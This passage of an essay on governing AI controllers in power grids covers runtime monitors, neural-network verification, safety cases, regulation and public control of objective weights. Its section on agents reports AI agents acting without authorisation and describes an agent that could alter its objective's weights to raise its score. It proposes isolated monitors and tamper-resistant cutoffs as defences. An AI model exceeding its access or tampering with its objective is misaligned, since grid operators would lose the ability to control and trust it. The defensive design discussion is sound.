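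*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the job as well as the learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the system is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a state from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, allowing for the system's inertia. The monitor adds a margin for how far the system could move between two checks. Suppose a tank must stay below 10 bar, its pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar a second, and the fallback needs five seconds to stop the rise. The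 tank is recoverable up to 9 bar. If the monitor checks every two seconds, it has to switch at 8.6 bar.

This depends on the sensor and on the figure of 0.2 bar. If a blocked pipe makes the pressure rise at 0.4 bar a second, the handover at 8.6 bar comes too late. A setting of 7 bar would be safer, but the fallback would control the plant more often, so the plant would benefit less from the learned controller.

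In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control once it has taken over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, allow control to return to the neural network and retrain it while the system is in use. This makes the network more useful, but the retrained network is no longer the one that engineers tested.

Grids raise two further problems. A chemical plant can often shut down safely, but a grid's fallback has to keep supplying power. Many fallbacks may also trigger at once. If 200 batteries are each discharging 2 MW and their monitors all stop them in response to the same voltage dip, the grid loses 400 MW when its voltage is already low.

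The fallback needs an objective as well. If it is an ordinary program that minimises cost, the panel's fairness rule stops applying whenever the fallback takes over. That is most likely to happen in an emergency, the situation the rule was meant for.

### Proving how bad the worst case can be

Some neural networks replace the dispatch calculation, and engineers can prove a limit on how badly small ones could go wrong. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented what they believed was the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems. It could determine which ranges of inputs a network would classify as safe or unsafe, and find small changes in the input that produced a wrong answer.

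Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, extended the idea to networks that choose each plant's output. Each neuron in such a network adds up its inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it isn't. If a yes-or-no variable represents each neuron's state, the whole network becomes a set of linear constraints. An optimiser can then search for the pattern of demand that makes the network fail worst:

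Choose demands *d* to maximise *ν*(*d*)

subject to 0.6·*D*ᵢ ≤ *d*ᵢ ≤ *D*ᵢ for every load *i*, and to the network's own equations

Here *ν* is the largest violation of a grid limit that the network's output would cause, and *D* is each load's maximum demand. If the optimiser finishes its search, no demand within the range can cause a larger violation.

The networks had three layers of 50 neurons, and the grids had up to 300 connection points. On average, the proven worst case was 6.7 times as large as the worst result among 100,000 sample cases. For the lines of a 118-point grid, the samples showed overloads of up to 15.6 MW, but the true worst case was 510.8 MW, more than 30 times as large. The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range, so training a network on a wider range than it will meet in use reduces them considerably.

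That work used the simplified equations that ignore changes in voltage. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses the full equations on grids with up to 793 connection points, and includes worst-case violations in the training. The table shows the largest voltage violations for neural networks that predict the voltage at every connection point. A value of 1 means the voltage is outside its limit by an amount equal to the grid's nominal voltage.

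| Connection points | Neurons in each of three layers | Worst in 5,000 tests, new training | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 100 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 150 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 250 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

No grid could reach 53 times its nominal voltage, so that bound only shows how wrong the network's answer might be. The new training lowers the bound to 0.35 times nominal, which Giraud and colleagues say may still be too high for widespread use. Grid operators usually keep voltages within about 5% or 10% of nominal. The true worst case may be less severe than the bound, because the search for some limits ran out of time.

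After this training, the network met demand at individual points on the largest grid with an average accuracy of about 85%, compared with about 90% after ordinary training. It was about 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver.

These proofs cover only the conditions the researchers specified. Both studies let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Venzke and colleagues left out higher demand because the grid often could not meet it without load shedding. The proofs therefore exclude the shortages in which the public's priorities matter most. The earlier study also assumes a fixed grid layout, and the later one does not yet cover how fast plants can change their output. Language models have billions of parameters, far too many for these methods to verify.

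The objective in both studies was to minimise cost. The same method could probably show how far a network might break a fairness limit, since that limit is a formula too, but it couldn't show that the panel had chosen the right limit.

### Running without authority, then with a little

Before letting a controller act, engineers can give it live data and record what it would have done, a practice often called running in shadow mode. This reveals faulty sensors and strange proposals at no risk to the plant. Operators at Yokkaichi went beyond this by acting on some of the six months of recommendations.

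Shadow running relies on the assumption that the controller's proposals would have worked as expected, because nobody sees their consequences. If the controller would have discharged half of a battery by 5 p.m. but the real battery stayed full, its next reading shows a full battery, and the test doesn't show how it would handle a half-empty one. A simulator can estimate the missing consequences, but the test is then only as good as the simulator. Shadow running also doesn't show how other people, such as competitors in an electricity market, would have responded to the controller's actions.

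Operators can then widen the controller's authority in stages. Dai and colleagues recommend expanding it only when each of five properties has a measurable signal, an agreed response and a named person to report problems to. The properties are that the system makes feasible decisions, copes with changed conditions and can recover, and that people can detect its faults and inspect its records.

For a 20 MW battery, a utility might first let the controller make changes of up to 1 MW, then 5 MW, then the full range. The shift engineer could return the controller to the previous stage if the filter corrected it more than five times in a day. The utility should set this limit before the trial, because it will find it hard to reduce the controller's authority after announcing savings.

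Small steps can also make a system seem safer than it is. In the RAND simulations, companies that could make large moves caused the trouble, and a year of 1 MW changes is weak evidence of how a system would handle a sudden change of 20 MW.

### How many hours a test needs

If failures occur at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ*, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

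e^(−*λT*) ≤ 0.05, so *T* ≥ 3.0/*λ*

A claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 hours requires about 30,000 hours (3.4 years) of testing without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours.

The 840-hour trial at Yokkaichi supports a claim of fewer than one failure in about 280 hours, or 12 days. More than four years without a problem would be enough for the 10,000-hour claim, but only if the controller had stayed the same, and Yokogawa seems to have changed it. An update may change how a learned controller behaves in situations unrelated to the reason for the update, so the count of hours without failure restarts after each update unless engineers can show that the old evidence still applies.

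Ten identical controllers running at once would produce 30,000 hours of operation in about four months. But if they are all in one region, they will all run in the same weather, such as a mild spring. Even a 30,000-hour test of one controller, which takes 3.4 years, has only about a 29% chance of including an event that happens once a decade on average. Simulated storms help if the simulator models the failures that occur in real storms, including frozen gas wells.

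In 1993, the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone could not establish the very low failure rates that people wanted from critical software. This limit is a good reason to combine testing with proofs and independent protection, but not to skip testing.

The count also depends on what testers call a failure. The controller in the outage example could make its four-minute cuts every day for years, and none of them would count toward the index.

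### A safety case for a grid controller

No single method is enough, so engineers have to show how the evidence fits together. They can do this with a safety case, which starts with the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives the evidence for each. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

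For a hypothetical learned controller, the main claim might be that it can control a town's 20 MW battery with acceptable safety for one year, at temperatures between −10°C and 35°C.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know how the controller could cause harm | Records of past faults, and a structured review with operators | An incident of a kind that is not on the list |
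| Its commands respect the grid's limits | Tests of the filter, and a proven worst case | A new line, or demand outside the proven range |
| The fallback takes over in time | Timed handovers on the real battery | A faster disturbance or a faulty sensor |
| Operators can manage without the controller | Unannounced drills | A failed or cancelled drill |
| The controller pursues the aim that the public chose | The panel's choices compared with the controller's, and measurements of effects outside the formula | The controller prefers plans that the panel rejects |
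| The case describes the system now in use | Version records and a review date | An update, or a change in the public's aim |

A conventional safety case would probably leave out the claim about the public's aim. To test it, organisers could show the panel 40 pairs of outcomes drawn at random from simulated operation, without saying which outcome in each pair the controller ranks higher. If the panel's choices differed from the controller's rankings on six pairs, and all six involved many brief power cuts, the engineers would know to check how the controller treats such cuts. Even if the two matched on all 40, they could still differ on up to about 7% of such pairs, by the same reasoning as for the testing hours. The panel also can't judge effects that the simulation leaves out, so someone has to measure effects outside the formula, such as complaints and damage to customers' equipment.

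People can end up using a safety case to defend a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The column on what would undermine each claim is meant to counter this habit, and someone who gains nothing from approval should fill it in.

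### People as the last safeguard

Safety cases often rely on an operator who can step in, but the operator needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act. On the night of the Texas storm, operators had nine minutes to restore the frequency and succeeded. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the grid collapsed less than a minute after the first large loss of generation, which is too fast for a person to prevent by overriding the controller.

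People also come to trust a system that is usually right. If 999 of every 1,000 proposals are good, an operator can approve all of them without a problem until a bad one comes. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at a utility in Ohio, and for more than an hour its operators did not realise that the alarms had stopped. The disturbance that began there cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Utilities can test for over-trust by putting known bad proposals into simulator sessions and counting how many the operators catch. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress narrows people's attention in a crisis, so the exercises should be hard as well as regular.

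The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases, but without the practice they need to handle them. An operator who has not dispatched a grid by hand for three years may be least able to do so on the day the software fails. One answer is to switch the controller off for a few shifts each month so that operators can practice. This loses some efficiency, which the utility should subtract when it estimates the controller's benefits.

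In December 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored supply within hours. A utility that had replaced its manual switches and dismissed those crews could not have restored power this way.

The hardest manual task is a black start, which means restarting a grid that has no power. Most large power plants need electricity to start, so operators begin with a few units that don't, such as hydroelectric plants or diesel generators, and use them to energise a line to a larger plant. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because too much demand at once would stop the plants again. Finally, they match the frequencies and voltages of the separate areas and join them.

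A learned controller is a poor tool for restoring power after a blackout unless its developers trained it on blacked-out grids, and the sensors and data links it depends on may also have no power. North American reliability rules require operators to train for restoration every year. Operators who adopt AI need those drills at least as much, and some drills should assume that the AI and its data are unavailable.

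### Standards and official guidance

The main international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, predates today's learned controllers. Even the lowest of its four safety integrity levels requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for a safety function that works continuously. Showing this by testing alone would take about 34 years, so the standard also relies on engineers tracing each safety requirement through the design to a test. That is hard when the behaviour comes from training. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the upper three levels. Work on a third edition has been under way for years.

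Plants usually avoid the problem by keeping the safety function separate from the AI, as the one at Yokkaichi did. Sharma and Pursiainen describe two newer documents that follow this approach. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 covers AI in safety-related functions, including the use of non-AI protection around equipment that AI controls. ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify that they can. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers without setting requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing TS 22440, which is meant to set requirements.

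IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. Under it, operators divide a plant's network into zones, restrict the connections between them, and match the protection to the skill and resources of the attackers they expect. These measures protect the public's aim as well as safety. In the storm-hit town, an intruder could put the warehouses ahead of the nursing home by changing the price of a person-hour from €130 to €100, without breaking any limit or setting off an alarm. The file that holds the weights therefore needs as much protection as the commands to the equipment.

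On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) lists the guidance's four principles: understanding the risks of AI, deciding whether a plant needs it, setting up governance and testing, and building in oversight and safe ways to fail. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn in particular of models that become less accurate as a process changes, and of AI that bypasses safety procedures.

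The guidance is advisory, so an operator's obligations depend on national law. Like the standards, it deals much more with keeping a plant safe and secure than with whether the plant's objective is the one the public wanted.

### Agents with access to plant

In 2026, AI agents did things they were not authorised to do on real computer systems, so an operator should not rely on instructions or training alone to keep an agent away from equipment it has no permission to use.

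In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that trust in an agent should depend on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. An agent that can open a circuit breaker needs many more controls than one that only summarises logs, because people may be hurt before anyone can close the breaker again. He also argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver or auditor. A second copy of the same model would be a weak approver, since it might make the same mistake.

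For most tasks on a grid, an agent doesn't need a connection that lets it send commands. It can study grid data that arrives over a one-way link, which hardware can enforce, and give its proposals to a person. If an operator lets an agent act, the filter, the monitor and the emergency shutdown should run on separate equipment that the agent can't reach or reprogram. The agent also shouldn't have a password for the file that holds the weights in its objective, because it could then change them to raise its score without improving anything else.

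These restrictions make agents slower and less useful. When an agent plans the order of repairs after a storm, they add a few minutes to a job that takes hours. Direct access is easier to justify where a response has to come within seconds, but language-model agents are poorly suited to that work, and relays and small controllers that engineers can test thoroughly already do much of it.

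## Who may set, inspect and change the objective

An AI agent should have no access to the file that holds an optimiser's weights, but some person or public body has to control it. On large grids, a legislature states the goal, a grid operator and the companies in its market write most of the formula, and a regulator approves changes.

### Who has authority now

| | New York | Great Britain | European Union |
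|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal in law | The state legislature for local utilities, Congress for the wholesale market | Parliament | The EU's legislators, with national targets added |
| Who writes the formula | The grid operator and market participants | The public system operator and the companies that sign the industry codes | Power exchanges for the day-ahead auction, grid operators for later corrections |
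| Who can see it | Anyone can read the rules; bids appear later, without names | Anyone can read the rules and see which offers the operator accepted | Anyone can read a description of the auction algorithm, but not individual orders |
| Who can overrule it | Federal regulators, courts, and the US energy secretary in an emergency | The regulator, courts, and ministers in an emergency | Regulators, courts, and EU governments acting together in an emergency |
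| Usual pace | 60 days for a federal decision, after months of committee work | Often a year or more for a disputed change | Up to six months for approval, after drafting and consultation |

New York's legislature sets goals for utilities and the state's Public Service Commission turns those goals into orders, but neither controls the dispatch formula. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) runs the wholesale market under rules that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve. To propose a change, NYISO normally needs its board's agreement and 58% of the votes in a committee of market participants. Generators, other suppliers and transmission owners together have 63% of those votes, so they could pass a change in committee without votes from consumers or environmental groups.

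This arrangement has already kept a carbon charge set by the state out of the dispatch formula. NYISO published a plan for the charge in December 2018, under which the state commission would set the price per tonne. Plants already paid for carbon permits under a regional scheme, but at a much lower price. The plan needed support from the state, the market participants and FERC, and it stalled.

The state has more control over local utilities, which decide matters such as the order of repairs after a storm. The law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *General powers of commission in respect to gas and electricity* lets the commission give utilities certain orders after an investigation and a hearing. For general rules, the New York State Department of State (2025) lists comment periods of 60 days for a proposal and 45 days for a revised one.

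Opening a case can be quick, but results take longer. On 13 January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced an initiative on connecting data centres and other large customers, and the New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026) followed on 12 February. Hochul signed a law on climate risks to utilities on 24 February 2022, and according to the Commission's *Order Initiating Proceeding* (2022), utilities had until 22 September 2023, almost 19 months later, just to submit their studies.

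The stated goal can also leave an important number undefined. In May 2026 New York's legislature replaced the state's 2030 greenhouse gas target with a 60% cut by 2040, "only to the maximum extent feasible and cost-effective". Caiazza (2026), in *Ratepayers Are Funding New York’s Green Energy Experiment*, complains that the state's latest cost report still doesn't define "cost-effective". He is a committed critic of the climate law, but he is right about this gap. Until someone defines the phrase, an engineer can't use it to set a value for a tonne of carbon.

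In Great Britain, Parliament has given the energy regulator, Ofgem, the main objective of protecting current and future consumers. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025) explains that this includes protecting their interests in secure supply, sustainable growth and the 2050 net-zero target. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which has been publicly owned since October 2024, has similar duties. Neither set of duties includes a rule for how much of one aim to give up for another.

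The industry's rules do include some of these numbers. They set the value of lost load at £6,000 per megawatt-hour for calculating what companies owe for imbalances, and this value applies when NESO has to cut customers off, the case that the Texas formula missed. The change entered the rule-making process in May 2014, Ofgem approved it in April 2015, and it took effect that November with a starting value of £3,000.

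In the EU, a 2015 regulation requires the day-ahead auction to maximise economic surplus, roughly what electricity is worth to buyers minus what it costs to produce. National regulators, or their joint agency ACER, approve the exchanges' methods. EU governments can act much faster when they agree. During the gas shortage of September 2022, the European Commission proposed capping many power plants' revenue at €180 per megawatt-hour. Governments adopted the cap about three weeks later, without a vote in the European Parliament. The cap did not change the auction algorithm, and it expired in June 2023.

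A legislature can limit a weight and let a regulator choose its value, as Germany's did. EU law requires grid operators to curtail renewable plants last, with some exceptions. German law turned this priority into a factor of between 5 and 15, and the national regulator chose 10 in 2020. Grid operators may therefore curtail one megawatt-hour of renewable power only if they would otherwise have to cut about ten from conventional plants. No citizens' panel took part, but anyone can look up the number and who chose it.

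### What the rules on AI require

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The infrastructure category, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

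The Act's high-risk category may leave out the software that matters most for public objectives. *Recital 55*, an explanatory passage, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. The European Commission's help page *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A grid can't function without dispatch, so AI that chooses which district loses power might not be high-risk, even though AI that watches for an overheating transformer could be. The Commission published draft guidelines on the category in May 2026, and *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls them "a narrow gateway". Conventional optimisers may not even count as AI, because earlier Commission guidelines exclude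 some software for mathematical optimisation.

The duties also do not apply until 2 December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Act covers high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have their own rule. A utility that changed only a weight might argue that the design had not changed. For factories, Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in products under the EU's machinery rules.

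Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. They will also have to document what the system is designed to optimise for. This is the closest the Act comes to regulating the objective, but the documentation is for the authorities, and providers of infrastructure systems normally check their own compliance.

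The EU's AI Act excludes critical infrastructure from three provisions that could help the public. Providers register these systems with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database. Operators don't have to assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights, although many public services must do so for other high-risk AI. People affected by a decision don't get the Act's right to an explanation. Security is a good reason not to publish technical details of a grid's defences, but a weaker reason to deny residents an explanation if software keeps choosing their district for power cuts.

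Ofgem's guidance of May 2025 covers a wider range of systems but adds no binding duties. Existing licence conditions, such as treating consumers fairly, still bind companies that use AI. The guidance describes good practice for making AI safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. It recommends that companies have clear accountability, usually up to board level in larger firms, and someone independent to challenge their decisions. The public had some influence over the guidance, because Ofgem researched how people felt about AI in the energy sector and consulted on a draft. But the guidance doesn't tell companies to ask the public what their systems should aim for.

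The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has published a white paper to inform operators about AI in real-time operations, but the paper sets no requirements. NERC's mandatory standards apply to control rooms with or without AI. For example, the people who operate the grid must hold a certificate, and security rules protect equipment whose misuse could disturb the grid within 15 minutes. A new standard normally needs a two-thirds vote from ten industry and public groups, two of which represent electricity users. This vote is a form of consent, but it comes mostly from the industry and covers only reliability rules.

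On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and disclose their AI policies. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), the utilities must then file reports twice a year, which the commission will use to decide what further rules it needs. The order only opened an inquiry and contains no findings about any system, though news coverage has called it an audit.

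According to Utility Dive, the existing uses of AI described in the order include predicting outages and electricity use, finding network capacity for large customers, and analysing drone images of trees near power lines. None of the uses it describes has AI choosing whose power to cut. The commission also lists risks such as invented answers, bias, wrong settings and cyberattacks, and will compare the utilities' procedures with accepted frameworks for governing AI.

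In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator to review how utilities use AI. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports their complaint that utilities are known to use AI but that the extent isn't public.

These texts support the claim that present rules govern safety and risk but do not require public consent to the objective. New York's order defines AI as working towards "human-defined objectives", and the EU's definition refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", but neither makes public agreement to those objectives a condition of using the system. Elected legislatures have consented to the broad goals on the public's behalf, but they seldom choose how much weight each goal gets. Experts can't simply derive the weights either, because no established science determines which goal a society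 should optimise (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026, *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*).

### Procedures for setting and changing a weight

A utility could start by publishing a register of every weight, limit and priority. In the storm-hit town, the entry for the repair software might list the price of one person-hour without power as €130, the body that chose it, the reasons for the choice, and a review date. It should also say that below about €116 the software would put the warehouses before the nursing home, since most residents would learn more from that figure than from the €130. A learned controller may contain no such number, so its entry would give the reward used in training and how often the controller's choices matched a panel's. New York could collect much of this by adding a few columns to its inventory.

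Someone independent should then compare the outcomes with the stated goal, using measures chosen beforehand. At least one of these measures should be something the formula leaves out, such as damage to customers' equipment. Britain has a partial precedent. After battery owners complained that NESO's control room kept passing over their cheaper offers, NESO began to publish how often it does this. Outsiders can use these figures to check whether NESO follows its formula, but not whether the formula reflects what the public wanted.

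A 2026 Virginia law made the utility Dominion propose measures of how fully its grid is used. The Vanguard USA's *Dominion puts Virginia grid utilization at 41% in filing* (2026) reports 41% utilization over a year but almost 80% at local peaks. The choice of measure matters because someone who wants fewer new power lines could quote the lower figure, while a utility that wants to build them could quote the higher one. Dominion asked for three to five years of data before regulators make any measure binding, but a group that had worked on the law said five years was a long time to wait. New York's governor has proposed an outside monitor for utilities that fail to keep energy affordable, according to a document published by the New York State Assembly.

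A citizens' panel could meet on a fixed cycle, perhaps every three years. Engineers would first publish a list of achievable plans and the values that lead to each. About 200 randomly chosen customers would study the list and choose a plan, and the regulator would have 60 days to respond. A fixed date stops officials from calling a panel only when they expect an answer they will like. If something changes between meetings, a short online session could deal with one narrow question.

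Between panels, customers also need a way to contest a weight. A challenge should concern a pattern, such as one district losing power in every shortage, because dispatch decisions are made every five minutes and letting everyone challenge each one would be unworkable. To limit weak cases, the rules could require 500 signatures or the support of a public advocate like Connecticut's consumer counsel. The regulator would have to publish the relevant outcomes, then correct the weight, refer it to the panel or explain why it should stay.

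Expiry dates would make somebody reconsider each weight even if nobody complains. The rules have to specify what happens when a weight expires, because software might treat a missing weight as zero. If that happened to the carbon weight in the two-plant grid, the dirtier plant would go back to 80 MW. It would be safer to keep the old value for up to six months while the panel meets, and then use a fallback value that an earlier panel had approved.

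An emergency may still require a change within minutes. The rules could name the officials who may make one, list the inputs they may alter, and cancel each change after 12 hours unless someone renews it. Under such a rule, ERCOT's 20,000 MW correction in 2021 could have ended about a day sooner, because keeping it after load shedding ended would have required a renewal. The operator should announce each change at once, and an independent reviewer should report on it within about three months. NYISO already has a slower form of automatic expiry. If its board makes an emergency rule without the market participants' agreement, the rule lapses after 120 days unless they approve it.

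### How binding each procedure would be

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process. It has six levels:

- Level 0: the authority decides alone.
- Level 1: a democratic process advises the authority.
- Level 2: the process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it under rules set beforehand.
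- Level 3: the decision is binding if it is feasible and within the question the process had to answer.
- Level 4: binding processes start automatically when a set condition occurs.
- Level 5: democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

They suggest that the case for handing over power is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when they can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. Their examples include decisions by AI systems that play a significant role in running "utility-scale infrastructure". Few households can opt out of the grid, so a choice about whose electricity to cut seems to meet all three tests.

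| Procedure | Level on its own | How it could become more binding |
|---|---|---|
| Published objective with reasons | 0 | The published weights come from a panel |
| Independent comparison of outcomes | 0 | A poor result automatically starts a binding panel (level 4) |
| Citizens' panel on a fixed cycle | 1 if it only advises | Its choice takes effect unless vetoed on set grounds (level 2), or is always binding (level 4) |
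| Right to contest | 0 | A successful challenge automatically starts a binding panel (level 4) |
| Expiry dates | 0 | Expiry automatically starts a binding panel (level 4) |
| Emergency override with later review | 0 while it lasts | A panel sets its limits beforehand |

Five of the six procedures, used on their own, leave all the power with the authority. They are still worth having, because a panel can't judge a weight it hasn't seen, but a utility shouldn't call them public control.

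A high level doesn't guarantee a good process. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, although Meta did not design the board to represent its users. They therefore also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, and whether the authority can legally commit itself to the result.

Level 2 seems the best aim for most weights on a grid. The regulator could reject the panel's choice only for published reasons, such as illegality or danger to the grid, and would be accountable for doing so. The Texas polls of the 1990s reached only level 1. At level 3, a regulator might break the law by promising to accept an answer before hearing the evidence, so the legislature would probably have to change the regulator's powers. One grid can also use several levels. For example, engineers could keep estimates of repair times at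 level 0 while the price of a person-hour is set at level 2.

### Keeping control outside the AI system

In *Sovereignty by Design*, Okamoto, a senior executive at the Japanese grid company TEPCO Power Grid, argues that people must keep the authority to limit or cut off the electricity that AI systems use for computing. Tamper-resistant hardware would store the rules for this, so that no AI software could rewrite them. Cooling and fire protection would stay on separate circuits. The article, written for the magazine of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, is his own opinion and not a CIGRE position.

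The proposal concerns the supply of electricity to AI, not how AI shares electricity among households. A 2025 Texas law already does something similar by requiring many new data centres to accept power cuts before a shortage reaches ordinary customers. The switch would be less useful for an AI system that helps run the grid. Turning off the controller would not correct a badly chosen weight in its objective, and the grid would immediately need a fallback.

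Okamoto's principle that AI may work within limits but must not be able to change them applies more widely. In the storm-hit town, the repair software could read its weights from a separate device, and changing a weight could require two keys, one from the utility and one from the regulator. Okamoto also wants organisations to control what their AI optimises, and warns that a person who picks from options an AI has generated isn't fully free to choose. His scheme can protect a decision the public has already made, but it would work just as well if two executives had the keys, so it doesn't ensure that the public decides.

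### Objections

Publishing a formula helps people who want to exploit it. In 2018 the American organ network OPTN changed its rules for donor hearts, and patients with certain temporary heart pumps moved up the waiting list. Hospitals then used those pumps much more often, probably in part to raise their patients' priority. The owner of a power plant would have similar reasons to study a dispatch formula.

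Keeping the formula secret gives little protection against large companies, though. In many markets they help to write it, and they can learn how it behaves by bidding every day, which residents cannot do. The simulated bidders learned this way from prices and their own profits. An operator could publish weights and reasons immediately but hold back individual bids and the grid's weak points. Live data need more caution, because publishing how much energy the batteries in Australia had stored made those with the same software move together more closely.

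Investors have a stronger complaint about frequent revision. The backup capacity in the earlier reserve example costs $60,000 a year, which it recovers in three hours of shortage if the value of lost load is $20,000. If a panel cut that value to $10,000 and prices followed, the same three hours would bring in only $30,000, and the next investor would demand a higher return or build elsewhere.

Investors can still plan for a fixed cycle more easily than for the sudden changes they already face, such as Texas's lower price cap. Weights that affect prices could change only after several years' notice. Britain already buys backup capacity four years ahead and offers new plants contracts of up to 15 years. The order of repairs after a storm doesn't affect such investments, so a panel could change it within weeks.

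Vendors may refuse to reveal how their software works, sometimes legitimately, because a company may have spent years developing a faster way to search for plans. But a utility can publish the software's objective without revealing how it searches, just as Europe's power exchanges describe their auction algorithm. The regulator can inspect further details in confidence.

The best time to insist on this is before signing the contract. In *Unified by Design*, a student article on AI-run grids, Khanna recommends that contracts require records of what the AI does, open audits, and standards that let a city change suppliers. Khanna also notes that it is unclear whether the utility, the vendor or the public authority would be liable if an AI agent damaged equipment by lowering the voltage too far. A contract could at least settle how the utility and the vendor share the cost.

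Officials may also use a panel to avoid blame. They could offer it three plans they already like, accept its choice and blame the public for the result. The alderman who overstated Eemnes residents' opposition to wind turbines showed how easily an official can misrepresent a finding. Making panels' decisions more binding could make blame-shifting worse, since a binding choice from a narrow set of options gives officials a better excuse.

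It would help if an independent organiser wrote the list of options, the panel could reject all of them, and a named official had to sign the final decision. The public could also check how often a panel changes the number that officials first proposed. If a panel has met four times and never changed one, the officials may already understand the public very well. The organiser could test this by giving a second random group the same evidence without telling it what the officials prefer.
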